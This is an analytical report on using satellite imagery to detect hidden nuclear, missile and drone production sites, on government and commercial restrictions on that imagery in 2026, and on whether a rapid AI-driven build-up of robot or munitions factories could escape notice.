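Commercial satellites photographed tunnels at Fordow, near the Iranian city of Qom, at least five years before the public learned that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant there. Brannan's *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed* describes two covered tunnel entrances and a pile of excavated material in a picture from June 2004. Little had changed by March 2005. Iran's military had tunnel sites all over the country, and Brannan thinks Fordow was originally just another one.

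Brannan (2009), in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, used later satellite pictures to work out when the enrichment project began. A picture from June 10, 2006 showed no sign of new work, but one from June 2007 showed building materials and possibly a cement store near the entrances. Iran told the IAEA that construction had started in the second half of 2007. The June 2007 picture was taken up to two weeks before that period began, and the amount of material on the ground suggested that work had already been going on for weeks or months.

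American, British and French intelligence agencies had watched the Iranian nuclear site for several years before their governments announced it on September 25, 2009. Spy satellites had recorded the digging, according to Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site*, but this was only one of several kinds of evidence. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official said the governments had waited because such a site "could have multiple uses" early in its construction. He said they had information about Iran's intentions from the start, but wanted the construction to confirm it.

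The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* says the evidence supported high confidence only in 2009, when Iran was installing the infrastructure for centrifuges. Overhead pictures could not have shown that work inside the mountain, so the agencies must have had other sources. Analysts outside government, who had only the pictures, needed to be told roughly where to look. Brannan's institute identified the site on the day of the announcement.

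IAEA inspectors visited a month later and found the plant at an advanced stage of construction but with no centrifuges installed yet, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to supply a power station but enough to enrich uranium for one or two bombs a year.

More evidence came from documents that Israeli agents took from a warehouse in Tehran in 2018. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2019), an American think tank, laid tunnel diagrams from this archive over a Google Earth image and found the entrances lined up. The halls are 80 to 90 m underground, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

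Old satellite pictures of the site can also be useful long after construction. Images from 2009 show crews digging what experts believe was a ventilation shaft, according to KVIA. In June 2025, American aircraft dropped 12 of their heaviest conventional bombs on the mountain above a shaft leading to the centrifuge hall, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026). CSIS thinks the attack's accuracy shows how much the attackers knew about the inside, possibly from blueprints.

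### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran itself announced its next underground nuclear project. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, the country's main enrichment site, and the head of the nuclear programme said Iran would build a replacement underground nearby. The new tunnels run into Pickaxe Mountain, about 2 km to the south. Outsiders have therefore known about the project almost from the beginning, but they still do not know what is inside the tunnels.

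The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023) reports the first measurements, from an Associated Press investigation. Researchers at the James Martin Center found four entrances, each about 6 m wide and 8 m high. They estimated from the spoil heaps and other satellite data that the facility was 80 to 100 m deep. *Natanz Spoil Piles*, an animation linked to that work, shows the heaps spreading over three years.

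A tunnel as wide and high as those entrances produces about 48 cubic metres of solid rock per metre, or about 72 once broken. A heap of 100,000 cubic metres could have come from about 1.4 km of tunnel, or from a short passage and a hall 10 m high with up to about 6,700 square metres of floor. CSIS adds that the volume of spoil does not show depth, because a level tunnel and a sloping one of the same length produce the same amount of spoil. The height of the mountain above the entrances is a better guide to depth, but only if the tunnels run roughly level.

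CSIS tracked the outside of the site in six years of Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images. It found heavy construction until April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026, and then the busiest use of the site's roads so far. In this last period, the area of bare soil shrank while the radar echoes grew stronger, which suggests paving and traffic more than fresh digging. Close-up images from July and August 2026 showed that crews had added concrete around the entrances and flattened or removed some of the spoil. CSIS concluded that the work had probably moved indoors.

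Analysts sometimes disagree even about what is visible outside. CSIS says excavation sped up between June and September 2025. *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) describes the late stages of construction in the same months, with no acceleration. In November 2026 President Trump said the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" there. Work may have slowed since August, or he may have meant nuclear activity.

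Israeli intelligence reportedly told the United States that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this from the images. It doubts that the site is ready to enrich uranium, partly because it saw only construction vehicles there. The lack of other vehicles is weak evidence, since centrifuges are small enough to arrive in an ordinary lorry. The site could also be the assembly plant that Iran announced, or be used for other nuclear work. CSIS said in an earlier analysis that images alone could not establish the site's full purpose.

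*New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* (Albright and Burkhard, 2025) describes a smaller tunnel complex, dating from 2007, in another part of the mountain. As of April 2025, IAEA inspectors had not visited either complex.

Behjatabad is even harder to interpret because Iran has not said what it is for. Sam Lair told Cook that its location and tunnel entrances resembled those of Iranian missile bases, but that it was too early to be sure. The Institute for Science and International Security said it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Spoil and dams at Kumchang-ri in North Korea had seemed much clearer evidence of a reactor, but the tunnels there turned out to be empty.

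### A missile-plant building under a hill

Builders in North Korea put up a factory building in the open and then buried it. *КНДР засипала землею нову будівлю на заводі, де виробляють ракети для РФ* (Ткачук, 2026) summarises the news service NK News's analysis of satellite images of the February 11 plant in Hamhung. The plant makes the Hwasong-11 short-range ballistic missiles that Russia has fired at Ukraine since late 2023.

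Between late 2024 and February 2026, crews built a hall of about 65 by 35 m in an isolated part of the plant. It looked like other production or assembly halls in North Korea's arms industry. In the spring of 2026 they covered it with earth and joined the mound to the hillside next to it. The analysts thought the earth cover was unusual for such a building and was probably meant to protect it from air attack.

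The earth did little to hide the building's existence, because satellites had already photographed it for more than a year. At 3 m resolution it filled about 250 pixels. Specialists also knew the plant very well. Arms Control Wonk's *Kim Jong Un’s Early Valentine’s Day Present* notes that another building there had red, green and blue roof tiles until workers replaced them all with red ones in 2023.

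The mound hides later changes, such as a new extension or equipment on the roof, and someone seeing the plant for the first time today might not notice the building. An analyst can measure the building in archived images, but the images do not show whether it is for assembling missiles, making parts or storing them.

*Mysterious annex at North Korean missile plant has analysts puzzled* (Höller, 2025) describes new construction at Chamjin, near Pyongyang, where part of the factory runs into a mountain. Analysts dated the start of the work to July 2024 but could not explain one of the new structures. State media have published photographs of the previous leader, Kim Jong Il, walking through tunnels there.

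Testimony from people who have worked inside can help, but it is often vague. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *No. 26 Factory* cites a defector who said he had worked at a secret munitions plant in the city of Kanggye. It is unclear whether he meant the partly underground No. 26 Factory or another plant.

### How long underground factories have taken

The Mittelwerk, a German rocket factory of the Second World War, shows how quickly a country could start production in existing tunnels. A state company began digging under the Kohnstein, a hill near Nordhausen, in 1936 to store fuel. By 1943 there were two main tunnels, each nearly 2 km long, with dozens of cross-tunnels between them. When fully laid out, the factory had 46 cross-tunnels, each about 150 m long. If the tunnels averaged 10 m wide, the floor area was roughly 100,000 square metres, the same as the hall in the calculation above.

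British bombers attacked Germany's rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, and before the end of that month the first prisoners arrived at the Kohnstein to convert its tunnels into a factory. The factory delivered its first V-2 missiles about four months later, around the end of December, but the tunnels had already taken about seven years to dig. At its peak the factory made more than 600 missiles a month, and it had made between 5,000 and 6,000 by the time American troops captured it in April 1945. It relied on forced labour from the Mittelbau-Dora camps, which also supplied other projects nearby. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the camps, and about 20,000 of them died.

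In 1967 soldiers began digging China's 816 plant into an untouched mountain near Fuling, in what is now Chongqing. It was meant to house a reactor that would produce plutonium for weapons. According to Chinese accounts, more than 60,000 people worked on it. They dug more than 20 km of tunnels with a floor area of about 104,000 square metres, and removed about 1.5 million cubic metres of rock and earth.

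The government stopped the project in 1984, when workers had finished about 85% of the construction. It had spent 740 million yuan, or roughly $300 million to $500 million at the exchange rates of the time. The plant never produced plutonium. It remained a state secret until 2002 and opened to tourists in 2010.

Going underground would delay a builder in a hurry by years, and satellites could photograph the excavated rock during that time. Modern crews can dig faster than China's soldiers did in the 1960s, and several new entrances appeared at Behjatabad within a year. But Iran was still working on Pickaxe Mountain in 2026, six years after announcing it. By contrast, xAI equipped an empty factory in Memphis in 122 days.

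### The enrichment hall at Yongbyon

Moving a factory into an existing building avoids the digging and delay of building underground. In November 2010, North Korea showed three visitors from Stanford University a uranium enrichment hall at Yongbyon, inside a building about 120 m long that had once been used to make reactor fuel rods. Through the observation windows, one of the visitors, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, saw what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges.

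The hosts said that work had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled international inspectors. Yongbyon was already one of the most closely watched places in the world. Satellite pictures had shown a new blue roof on the building, but nobody outside government had publicly identified what was under it. North Korea had said in 2009 that it would enrich uranium, but the public learned where only because North Korea chose to show the hall to its visitors. Hecker doubted that the engineers could have built it in 19 months without practising somewhere else first.

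Analysts had more success identifying a new building that looked like one they already knew. *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (Van Diepen, 2026) discusses a second plant at Yongbyon, which observers identified as a possible enrichment plant in June 2025. North Korea published photographs of the inside a year later, after Kim Jong Un visited on June 3, 2026. The building resembles the enrichment plant at Kangson, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026), and the IAEA said that the layout in the photographs was consistent with it. The 2010 hall had no such resemblance because its building was constructed decades earlier for another purpose.

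### Iraq's undeclared sites

Iraq hid a much larger operation above ground in the 1980s. It enriched uranium with huge electromagnets at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and was building a copy of that plant further north, at Ash Sharqat. The United States had used this method during the Second World War but gave it up as very inefficient, so few analysts expected anyone to revive it.

The Tarmiya plant needed a great deal of electricity, which should have been a useful clue, but inspectors later reported that the power came through a buried cable from a substation several kilometres away. They also reported that the site had no security fence. American aircraft bombed the plant during the 1991 Gulf War without knowing what it was for.

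The programme came to light after the war, when Iraq's defeat had given international inspectors access to the country. An Iraqi defector described it, and American satellites photographed crews moving large, round metal objects. In June 1991 the inspectors caught up with a convoy of lorries near Fallujah and photographed the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Specialists recognised parts of the magnets, and Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

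The Los Angeles Times' *Diplomacy in the lead on Iran nuclear issue* notes that American agencies missed major signs of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, then wrongly concluded before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had restarted it.

### The reactor at al-Kibar

Syria disguised a new building. In about 2001 it began to build a reactor at al-Kibar, in a dry valley beside the Euphrates. The design was similar to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which has a distinctive tall central section. Builders surrounded the Syrian reactor with extra walls and gave it a flat roof, so from above it looked like a plain square box about 47 m wide. They laid the cooling pipes to the river underground and built no obvious power lines or air defences.

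American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not explain it. Photographs taken inside revealed that it was a nuclear reactor. Israel obtained them in early 2007, reportedly from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. They showed the top of the reactor core during construction, with its rows of openings for fuel and control rods. Israel bombed the site on September 6, 2007, and the CIA released some of the photographs in April 2008.

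Analysts outside government found the building in commercial images only after the attack, once press reports had narrowed the search to the Euphrates in eastern Syria. It covered about 2,200 square metres, or 22 Sentinel-2 pixels. Kitware's construction-finding program, GeoWATCH, would discard a site of that size unless crews had disturbed enough ground around it.

The table separates what satellites could show at each site from the evidence that revealed its use.

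| Site | What was visible from above | What revealed its use |
|---|---|---|
| Fordow, Iran | Tunnel entrances and spoil by June 2004 | Secret intelligence, announced in September 2009, then inspection |
| Pickaxe Mountain, Iran | Tunnels and spoil after the 2020 announcement | Still unconfirmed |
| Buried hall at Hamhung, North Korea | The complete building by February 2026 | Still unknown |
| First enrichment hall, Yongbyon | An old building with a new roof | Invited visitors in November 2010 |
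| Tarmiya, Iraq | Large industrial buildings | A defector and inspectors in 1991 |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | A plain square building | Photographs from inside, obtained in 2007 |

### Many small workshops

Ukraine has hidden much of its drone industry by spreading it out. Ukrainian officials put the number of drone makers at about 500, up from seven before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The defence ministry said in March 2025 that it had bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, 96% of them from Ukrainian makers. For 2025, it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video link, often straight into a target. Purchases and plans are only a rough guide to output.

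Some of these companies are large, but many work in basements, garages and rented offices. Suppose ten people in a workshop each assemble five FPV drones a day for 300 days a year. The workshop would make 15,000 drones a year, so 300 such workshops could make all 4.5 million. At 200 square metres each, they would occupy 60,000 square metres in total, more than half the floor area of the Mittelwerk. But each workshop would fill only two Sentinel-2 pixels, and change detection would miss it because the building was there before the war.

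Small FPV drones suit this kind of production because one person can lift all the parts and assemble them at a bench. Production of larger weapons is harder to split up. The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of product discussed so far.

| Product | Suited to small workshops? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drones | Yes | Light parts, assembly by hand and simple tests |
| Long-range attack drones | Partly | Small sites can make the parts, but assembly needs a larger shed |
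| Artillery shells | Partly | Workshops can machine the cases, but forging needs heavy presses and filling needs a site safe for explosives |
| Large solid-fuel missiles | No | Casting a motor needs special buildings, with wide gaps between them |
| Warships and submarines | No | The hull needs a large hall or dock beside water |

Long-range drones can be made in one large complex or across many scattered sites. Russia makes its Geran-2 in the huge complex at Alabuga. The Ukrainian company Fire Point, which told the Associated Press in August 2025 that it was making about 100 of its FP-1 long-range drones a day, spreads the work over many undisclosed sites. Dispersal makes production somewhat less efficient, since parts have to travel between sites and each site needs its own managers and inspectors. It also prevents a single Russian missile from stopping production.

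Russia has still found and struck some Ukrainian workshops, presumably with help from informants, intercepted communications or careless photographs. It has also repeatedly hit the much more conspicuous drone factory that the Turkish company Baykar was building near Kyiv. Drones can be made in basements, but the explosive in their warheads has to come from a plant that can make it safely, and such plants are hard to disguise.

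## Who can cut off access to the pictures?

Researchers outside government rely heavily on two American companies, Planet and Vantor. Planet's daily images revealed the silo field at Yumen, and close-up images from Vantor, then called Maxar, helped identify the silos at Jilantai. The US government licenses both companies and is also a major customer. *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, notes that both have extensive federal contracts, including with military and intelligence agencies. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, gave Maxar a ten-year contract worth up to $3.24 billion, far more than any newspaper or university spends on satellite pictures.

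### The Middle East restrictions of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf. In early March, Planet began delaying new pictures of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours, according to an AFP report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). The delay did not cover Iran, and Planet did not say whether the US government had asked for it. The following week, Planet extended the delay to 14 days. A spokesperson quoted in Arab News' *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* said the company wanted to stop adversaries from using the pictures as "tactical leverage".

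On April 4 Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold pictures of Iran and the surrounding region at the US government's request. The policy applied to all pictures taken since March 9, and Planet expected to keep it until the war ended (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Reuters). The company would still release some pictures case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Planet said in its email that the government had asked all providers to comply "voluntarily", according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

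Planet would not say how much of the region the policy covered. BBC reporters checked its customer portal and found that the policy seemed to cover most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza (BBC, *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*). Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, thought nobody had restricted such a large region before (Gohd, 2026, *'It probably will start a precedent'*).

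Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the request went to all providers. Vantor had already limited who could order or buy pictures of parts of the Middle East, using a right it had reserved for years. It told Gohd that it had not imposed these controls in response to "a specific U.S. government request". That may well be true, but a company with billions of dollars in government contracts may not need a specific request to restrict access. An imaging expert told the BBC that "voluntary compliance" by companies with military contracts can be a commercial decision.

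Planet had reopened its Middle East archive by July 5, after nearly four months, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Two days later the United States resumed its attacks on Iran, but some new Planet pictures still reached the press. *Oil spill from shadow fleet tanker spreading off Oman, satellite images show* (Cartier and Saul, 2026) used one of the Omani coast from July 19, and Reuters distributed another of a Saudi airport from September 18.

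By November, though, journalists were again reporting that the restrictions were in force. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a New York Times opinion video that said the restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (November 30, 2026) and the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (December 2, 2026) gave similar accounts. It is unclear from these reports whether Planet tightened its rules again after July or had reopened only part of the archive. In early December 2026, then, restrictions were still in force, but with exceptions.

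The exceptions were wide enough for analysts to keep finding construction in the region. They reported the new buildings at al-Duwadimi in October and the tunnels at Behjatabad in November. The restrictions also explain little of the delay at al-Duwadimi, because work there had been visible for about 11 months before March 9, and customers could have bought Planet's pictures of it then.

A delay of four or 14 days matters a great deal to reporters checking who bombed a school, but hardly at all to someone looking for a factory that takes a year to build. An indefinite hold is more serious, but Planet's satellites kept taking pictures during it, so the hold would hide a builder only until the archive reopened and analysts could look back through the missing months.

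### Licences, contracts and a government portal

The US government also has formal powers that it did not need to use on Planet. An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to operate an imaging satellite. Under many of these licences, the department can order the company to temporarily stop taking or distributing pictures of an area to protect national security or foreign policy, a power known as shutter control. Unlike Planet's hold, an order to stop taking pictures would leave a permanent gap in the archive.

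Since 2020, a satellite's standard licence has not included shutter control if customers can get much the same pictures from foreign companies, because an order would only send them to a foreign supplier. Shutter control applies when only other American companies sell comparable pictures, or when no one else does.

SatNews describes shutter control as rarely used, and buying the pictures has sometimes been easier. In October 2001, a Pentagon agency bought exclusive rights to pictures of Afghanistan from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite, as the United States went to war there. It paid about $1.9 million for the first month.

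In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, which bars American companies from selling pictures of Israel that are more detailed than those available from foreign companies. For more than 20 years the Commerce Department set the limit at 2 m, at which a car covers about two pixels. The limit also applied to the Palestinian territories. French satellites were offering 50 cm pictures by about 2012. This competition did loosen the rule, but not until 2020, when the department changed the limit to 40 cm after archaeologists and other researchers had pressed it to.

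In March 2025 the United States cut off Ukraine in a different way, by suspending Ukrainian users' accounts on a government portal that shares commercial pictures the government has already paid for. Maxar ran the portal, but the government made the decision. Коваленко (2025) reported on March 12, in *Maxar відновила доступ до супутникових знімків для України*, that access was back within a week. Ukraine also had other suppliers, including the Finnish radar company ICEYE, from which a Ukrainian charity had bought the use of a satellite in 2022. A country or research group that got all its pictures through the portal would have received no new ones during such a suspension.

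The United States may tighten its controls. According to NEWSru.co.il, the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to plan comprehensive regulation of the industry, particularly of companies that regularly supply the government. Such a plan could turn voluntary requests into binding conditions.

### What other suppliers can replace

During the blackout, reporters used free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites to check satellite images published by Iranian state-linked media. The Iranian images showed damage to American bases in detail, but they came from one side in the war. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that The Washington Post identified the locations shown in 128 of them and compared 109 with Sentinel-2 images. The newspaper documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces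 of equipment at 15 sites. Sentinel-2's 10 m pixels could help confirm that a building had changed, but they would have shown little of the equipment inside a base.

The European Union has also delayed Sentinel satellite pictures at Washington's request. Washington asked on May 26 for a delay to pictures of the Gulf, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). On July 13 the Council of the EU (2026) ordered a 24-hour delay for Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data over part of the Gulf of Oman. On July 29 the Council's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the publication of that decision void, without giving a reason. The same day, the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026) that the European Commission had confirmed the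 delay was in place. It is unclear whether the delay still applies.

A one-day delay matters little when observing slow events. Hilotin's *Eye in the sky* reports that in October, Sentinel-2 images showed 19 ship-to-ship cargo transfers under way at once near the Omani port of Sohar, and a factory would stay in place much longer than those ships.

For close-ups, Airbus is the most direct replacement for Vantor because its optical pictures are just as sharp. But French law lets the government restrict sales, and France is an American ally. ICEYE also sells close-ups, but they are radar pictures, which fewer people can read.

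The United Arab Emirates has gone further and acquired its own radar satellites. The Emirati company Space42 has five, built with ICEYE. Kelevitch says that Washington cannot switch them off but that the country still depends on Finnish export policy. Government-owned satellites are also of little use to outside researchers unless the government shares the pictures.

Chinese companies are the suppliers least likely to follow an American request. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily provide the pictures that American companies were withholding, according to NEWSru.co.il. But a Chinese company would be a poor source of pictures of new silos in China's Gansu province. The United States has also imposed sanctions on several Chinese imagery companies, so American researchers may not be able to buy from them.

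| Supplier | What it can replace | What it cannot replace | Who can restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 | Finding large sites and dating the work | Close-ups that identify equipment | European Union |
| Airbus | Vantor's optical close-ups | Planet's daily coverage | France |
| ICEYE | Close-ups of shape and metal, in any weather | Colour and easily readable detail | Finland |
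| Chinese companies | Close-ups of most other countries | Reliable access to pictures of China | China |

Planet's archive of nearly daily 3 m pictures is the hardest to replace. Without it, researchers could still find a silo field in the free Sentinel images, as Lee did at Ordos, but a small annex like the one at Yongbyon would be much harder to find.

### What a close-up costs

Switching suppliers also costs money. Prices vary with the satellite, the urgency and the publishing rights, but resellers have typically charged about $15 to $25 per square kilometre for an archived picture with 30 to 50 cm resolution, and $25 to $60 for a new one. The usual minimum order is 25 square kilometres from the archive or 100 for a new picture. An archived picture of one factory therefore costs roughly $375 to $625, and a new one $2,500 to $6,000, even if the factory fills less than 1% of the frame. Some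 online resellers accept smaller orders and charge a few hundred dollars for a new picture.

At the standard prices, one new picture a month of one site costs at least $30,000 a year. A small research group could perhaps watch a few sites that way, but it could not check every suspicious building in a large country. The search in the earlier example left 307 sites that needed a closer look. One archived picture of each, at $500, would cost about $150,000, and one new picture of each at least $770,000.

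Many outside analysts rely on pictures that companies give away or discount. Planet has offered university researchers limited free access to its 3 m resolution images, and Maxar long supplied newsrooms with free close-ups, which brought it publicity. This makes analysts more dependent on the companies' goodwill, because a company can stop giving pictures away without a government order or a breach of contract.

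### Pictures of the United States

The United States has the most influence over commercial imagery, and most of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are based there. If the government decided that a robot or munitions plant at home was vital to national security, it could ask American satellite companies to withhold pictures of the site, or order some of them to. Shutter control depends on the security interest involved, so it can apply to sites in any country, including the United States. This is only a possibility, and the 2026 restrictions were meant to protect troops in a war, which is a much easier request for a company to accept.

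Foreign satellites and those with free pictures would still record a large site. To keep a large factory out of public view, the European Union would have to withhold its Sentinel pictures for months, not 24 hours, and it seems unlikely to do that for an American factory in peacetime. Close-ups would be easier to restrict, because few companies sell them and Washington could ask Airbus or the French government for help. A restriction could therefore make it much harder to tell what a plant was for, even though anyone could see that it existed.

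A small restricted area could also reveal the site. In 2018 Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists found that the Russian map service Yandex had blurred more than 300 buildings and bases in Israel and Turkey. The blurring showed people where to look, and other services had clear pictures of the same places. To avoid this, the government would have to restrict a whole county or state, and farmers, insurers and local officials who use the pictures would soon notice.

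## Could an AI-driven build-up of robot or munitions factories stay hidden?

Some researchers expect AI to make industry grow much faster than it ever has. AI systems would design factories, direct the people building them and later control the robots that replace those people. Much of the output would go into building more factories, so capacity might double in a year or less. A country or company that did this in secret could gain a large lead in robots or weapons before outsiders noticed.

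### How fast could factories multiply?

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson expect three stages of AI-driven industrial growth. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the physical work, and the robots and factories together can produce a copy of themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

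AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, sets a similar build-up in 2028. The United States and China create special economic zones with few regulations, where an AI system plans the factories and instructs construction workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the zones make a million robots a month. Their capacity would double in about a year if they were self-sufficient, but trade with the ordinary economy makes it double faster. The one-year estimate is based partly on car factories, which produce about their own weight in cars within a year. A fully robotic economy might therefore reproduce itself about as quickly.

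Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that robots did all the work but that production methods stayed as they were in 2017. Few extra factories are worth building today because nobody would be free to work in them. An automated economy could build robots to run them, so it could reinvest nearly everything it made. Binder calculated that it would double about once a year, or in less than two years after allowing for construction time. Growth would start more slowly because few robots exist yet, and electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time.

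*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, suggests that the physical obstacles are larger. Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Robots also need reducers, precise gears that convert a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger motion. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, and the world's output of some types would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

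Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. AI 2027 describes a world making 12 million robots of all kinds a year by the end of 2028. If those were all humanoids, humanoid output would have to double about every four months from its 2025 level.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion and mostly leave out robots building robots, so this is not a direct rebuttal. But their building times come from real projects, and an AI planner would have to build much faster to double capacity every few months.

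Output of a single product can grow much faster than the whole economy if a government redirects existing industry. American tank production grew nearly 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling every five to six months, according to Denain and Rivière. Car factories that switched to military vehicles made this kind of growth possible. American and European production of artillery shells grew 1.7-fold a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, doubling about every 16 months. A rapid weapons build-up therefore doesn't need an industrial explosion and may not need many new buildings.

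### How much floor would the factories need?

Humanoid robots can be built in little factory space. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) describes a 58,000-square-foot plant (about 5,400 square metres) in Hayward, California, with a planned initial capacity of 10,000 home robots a year. One passage in it counts a second site towards that capacity, so the floor area per robot may be higher. Agility Robotics' RoboFab has 70,000 square feet (6,500 square metres) and the same target. Denain and Rivière assume RoboFab will reach 60% of that target, which gives about one robot a year per square metre, close to the figure for cars.

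Tesla is building a factory in Texas where it wants to make 10 million Optimus humanoids a year. AutoSpies' *Tesla Targets Production Of 10 Million Optimus Robots Annually* (2026) reports that permit documents show 5.2 million square feet (480,000 square metres) of new buildings there. Teslarati says Optimus will share that space with other projects. Even if Optimus had all of it, the plant would have to make about 20 times as many robots per square metre as RoboFab to meet that target.

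The best available comparison for a munition is the Geran-2 attack drone. The large buildings at Alabuga cover about 300,000 square metres. If they made all of the roughly 60,000 long-range drones a year, including decoys, that Ukraine attributed to Russia in 2025, that would be about 5 square metres of building area per drone produced annually. The table scales up these figures and those for the hypothetical FPV drone workshop described earlier.

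| Plant | Basis for yearly output | Floor for 1 million a year (square km) | Floor for 100 million a year (square km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X, Hayward | Planned capacity of 10,000 | 0.54 | 54 |
| RoboFab | 60% of its 10,000 target | 1.1 | 110 |
| RoboFab | Estimated current output, at most 500 | 13 | 1,300 |
| Tesla, Texas | Long-term target of 10 million | 0.05 | 5 |
| Alabuga | About 60,000 drones | 5 | 500 |
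| FPV workshop | 15,000 drones in 200 square metres | 0.013 | 1.3 |

The range is wide because most of these plants have not reached their planned output. New plants also have idle floor space while workers learn and suppliers catch up. At about one robot per square metre a year, making a million robots a year would take roughly three times the floor space of Alabuga's large buildings, or about half the floor space CNN found at expanding Chinese missile sites since 2020. On a single level, it would fill some 11,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, and analysts have found much smaller buildings.

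Factories making 100 million robots a year would need more floor space than all the world's car plants, which make about 90 million vehicles a year. No government could build that much new factory space without satellites recording it. But the world's car plants already contain a lot of suitable floor space.

RoboFab's floor area leaves out most of the plants that make its gears, motors and batteries, whereas 1X makes many of its own parts at Hayward. The totals for a whole supply chain would therefore be larger than the figures in the table, though many of the extra buildings would look like ordinary engineering works.

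### What does a late discovery cost?

If capacity doubles every T months and nobody notices the programme for L months, capacity grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) in the meantime. The table applies this to some of the detection lags from earlier cases.

| Detection lag | Example | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Annex at Yongbyon | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.1 |
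| 3 months | Ordos silo field | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 15 months | Yumen silo field | 1.5 | 2.4 | 32 |
| 3 years | First silo at Jilantai | 2.8 | 8 | 4,096 |

If capacity doubled every year, it would grow about 2.4-fold before the public learned of the build-up, assuming a lag like the one at Yumen. A rival that then started from the same original capacity and grew at the same rate would remain behind by a factor of about 2.4. If capacity doubled every three months, that factor would be 32.

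How much that matters depends on the starting point. Going from 1,000 robots a year to 32,000 would hardly change the balance of power, but going from 1 million to 32 million could. The 4,096-fold increase mainly shows that nobody could keep doubling output every three months for long. A programme that started at 10,000 robots a year would be making 41 million a year after three years, and the supply of gears alone would probably have stopped it well before then.

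Rapid growth also makes more construction visible at any one time. If a factory takes C months to build and capacity doubles every T months, the total floor space, including unfinished buildings, must be 2^(C/T) times the floor space in use. For a nine-month build and a one-year doubling time, that factor is about 1.7, so there would be about seven factories under construction for every ten working. If capacity doubled every three months, there would be 70. Analysts could examine many open foundations and bare steel frames, the stages of construction that reveal most about a building.

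Having more sites also makes it more likely that analysts will find one by luck. Suppose they have a 50% chance of finding and recognising any one site within 15 months, with the same chance each day until they find it. If there are 20 such sites and the finds are independent, they have a 50% chance of finding at least one within about three weeks. The rest should then be easier to find, as happened with the silo fields.

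Satellite images reveal a build-up only if analysts can recognise the sites. The missile silo fields were recognisable because they had identical domes at regular intervals in empty desert. A robot factory could look like a parcel depot, and analysts would be no more suspicious of 20 parcel depots than of one.

### New factories on open ground

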